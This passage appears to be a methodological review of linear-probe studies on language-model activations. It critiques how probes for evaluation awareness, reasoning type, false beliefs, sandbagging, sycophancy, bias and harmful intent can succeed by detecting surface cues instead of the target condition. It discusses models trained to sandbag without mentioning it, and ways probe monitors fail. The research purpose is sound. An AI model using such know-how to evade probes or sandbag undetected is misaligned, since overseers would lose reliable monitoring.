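The first probe therefore detected almost nothing but format. When the requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, it still classified nearly all of them as ordinary use, so formal language was not the cue. The probe trained on all four groups showed the reverse pattern, with effects of about 96 points for condition and 3 for format.

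*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) summarises that probe's result as the recovery of a genuine signal about context, which is a stronger conclusion than the design supports. All the ordinary texts came from one collection of user requests, and all the evaluation texts came from other sources. The test set was a random fifth of the same four groups, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the sources. The length matching also covered only two of the groups, and the MuTual lines were shorter than the rest.

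Devbunova's own results give another reason for doubt. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, yet the second probe classified every MuTual line as an evaluation. The safety prompts are requests for harmful help, and neither such a request nor the first line of a dialogue has to reveal a test in its wording. The second probe may therefore have learned what MuTual lines look like. Holding out a whole source, such as MuTual, from training would test this.

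Devbunova treats the MuTual lines as a proxy for conversational evaluation and acknowledges that the study tested only linear probes on one model. The first probe's failure is the more reliable result because it depends mainly on the contrast between the original and rewritten requests.

Rewriting the requests also introduced a new cue. DeepSeek-V3, which rewrote them, sometimes filled in answers. The probe at first classified only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but this rose to 94–95% once Devbunova removed the answers, so the added text had hidden part of the effect. DeepSeek rewrote only ordinary requests, so its style may be another cue. Experimenters can avoid this by having the same model rewrite the texts in both conditions.

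### When a cue and a condition always coincide

Some researchers try to remove format from the activations by calculation instead of writing new trials. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B distinguishes deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation). They took 250 problems from a benchmark for each type of reasoning. A probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy.

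Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each problem's activations from its benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. When they subtracted these predictions from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

This does not follow, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. Predicting activations from the benchmark amounts roughly to subtracting that benchmark's average:

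r_i = h_i − (average activations for the benchmark of problem i)

After that subtraction, all three groups have nearly the same average, so a linear probe can barely separate them. Its accuracy would fall to chance even if the model represented the types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that this step may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length. The subtraction would be safer in a balanced crossed design, where each format contains every type of reasoning equally often, because removing a format's average would then preserve the differences between types.

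Another of their checks looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. But only the abduction problems have two options, so it should identify all of those and guess half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 66.7%.

The study does show that these data can't separate reasoning from format. A probe for the benchmark was also 100% accurate, because the two sets of labels are identical.

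Sometimes experimenters can fill part of an empty cell with new trials. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If the questions are either easy ones about older facts or ones about events after the model's training data ends, the correctly answered questions are almost exactly the older ones. A probe can then predict correctness just by detecting a mention of 2025. The researchers added obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong, so they could train a probe on older questions alone, where the date no longer predicts the label. The opposite cell, with correct answers about events after training, is much harder to fill.

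Choo and colleagues crossed condition with topic by writing 210 scenarios, each with one request for every combination of their three labels, so the scenario could not reveal the label. These requests make up only half of their training data. In the other half, some combinations came mainly from particular benchmarks.

Crossing also can't separate a cue from a condition that the cue defines. Choo and colleagues used the verbs in a request to label whether it would change anything in the world. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plans to book one. On requests designed to mislead about this label, the Llama probe was still 97% accurate and the bag-of-words classifier 79%. On requests designed to mislead about whether processing is needed, their accuracies were 67% and 44%. High accuracy on the first label is less surprising because particular words determine it.

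### A crossed design for false beliefs

The same method works for false-belief stories. Suppose Mia and Ruth both see a ball in a box, and Leo then moves it while one sleeps and the other watches. The question is where one of them thinks the ball is. The table shows whether that person's belief is true or false.

| End of the story | Question about Mia | Question about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Leo moves the ball while Mia sleeps and Ruth watches. | False | True |
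| Leo moves the ball while Ruth sleeps and Mia watches. | True | False |
| Leo moves the ball while Ruth watches and Mia sleeps. | False | True |
| Leo moves the ball while Mia watches and Ruth sleeps. | True | False |

Every story contains "sleeps" and "watches", so neither word reveals the condition. Nor does a phrase like "Mia sleeps", which occurs in two trials with a true belief and two with a false one. The last two rows are necessary because the person who sleeps always comes first in the other two. With only those two rows, a probe could use the rule that the first person named has a false belief.

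A probe could still succeed with this design if the model had merely matched the name in the question with the word "sleeps" beside the same name in the story. To rule that out, the experimenters would have to describe the events in other words, for example by having a character leave the room instead of sleeping.

Each additional cue increases the number of trials the experimenters need. With two conditions and k cues that each have two values, a fully crossed design has

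2 × 2^k

cells. Four cues require 32 cells, so the 76 trials of the 2023 false-belief experiment would provide only two or three for each. Experimenters therefore have to decide beforehand which cues matter most, and a simple text classifier can help them find these.

### Removing the telltale words

If a few words reveal the condition, experimenters can delete them and test the probe again. Boxo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, with probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The model's instructions or written reasoning sometimes mentioned the behaviour openly. Filtering out this evidence lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

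If experimenters only withhold the activations at the telltale words from the probe, later tokens may still carry the same information, because attention can pass it forward. Deleting the words from the text and rerunning the model prevents this, but it also changes the model's input.

Boxo and colleagues also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The missing words may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different texts and the extra training may have changed how the models represent the behaviour. With an AUROC of 0.51, the sandbagging probe was useless on these models, but a newly trained probe might have found the information in their activations.

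The fall was much larger in *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), where the AUROC of probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the probes reversed the ranking, so the activations still separated the two groups well.

For example, suppose a probe adds 5 to a request's score for an alarming word and subtracts 1 for detailed instructions. Malicious requests contain both, and harmless ones contain neither.

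| | Malicious | Harmless | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarming words deleted | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the alarming words can also create a new cue. If those words occur only in malicious requests, only those requests become shorter and less grammatical. Either effect could reverse a ranking. In both cases, the result shows that the original probe depended heavily on the deleted words, but it doesn't show whether the model represents intent.

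To find out how much information remains, experimenters should delete a similar number of words from the harmless requests, then train a new probe on the edited texts and test it on others. *The Illusion of Intent* also uses pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. Training on such pairs made the probes more robust in a small pilot study.

Deleting a cue sometimes removes the condition too. In "Ned leaves and is unaware that a wind blows the apple to ground", the experimenters can drop "is unaware that". Ned still leaves before the apple falls, so readers can infer that his belief is false. But removing "sleeps" from "Mia sleeps while Leo moves the ball" removes the only reason to think Mia missed the move. Even a probe that tracked the situation perfectly would fail on the edited sentence. Before testing the probe, the experimenters can ask people questions about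 the edited stories to check that the condition is still there.

### Replacing the harmful content

Another option is to replace words and keep the rest of the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used to train them. A simple classifier that counted words or short phrases scored 84% to 100% on similar data, usually above 95%.

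Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In another test, GPT-4o also rephrased the resulting harmless requests. The table shows results for three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The last row shows probes trained on other collections of harmful requests, so the test phrasing was less similar to their training data.

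| Requests | Content | Phrasing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | Familiar | About 99% |
| Harmful content replaced | Harmless | Familiar | 21–37% |
| Replaced and rephrased | Harmless | Changed | 83–100% |
| From other datasets | Harmful | Less familiar | 2–43% |

The four rows form an approximate crossed design. The probes mostly classified requests with familiar phrasing as harmful and other requests as harmless, whatever the content. The last row is needed to see this because the rephrased requests were all harmless, so a probe that classified any unfamiliar text as harmless would also have scored 100% on them.

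The probes relied on alarming words as well as phrasing, and classified between 40% and 80% of a set of harmless questions containing them, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

GPT-4o was told to choose words that resembled the originals, and some of its replacements were awkward, such as "make a bread", which is not correct English. Some errors on the edited requests may therefore come from odd wording. Rephrasing changed both the sentence pattern and the awkward words, so the recovery in accuracy doesn't show which change mattered.

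When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. But the reported test used the original datasets, where phrasing varied with content, so the models' answers could depend on the same cues as the probes. Asking the models about "How to make a bread" would be a better test.
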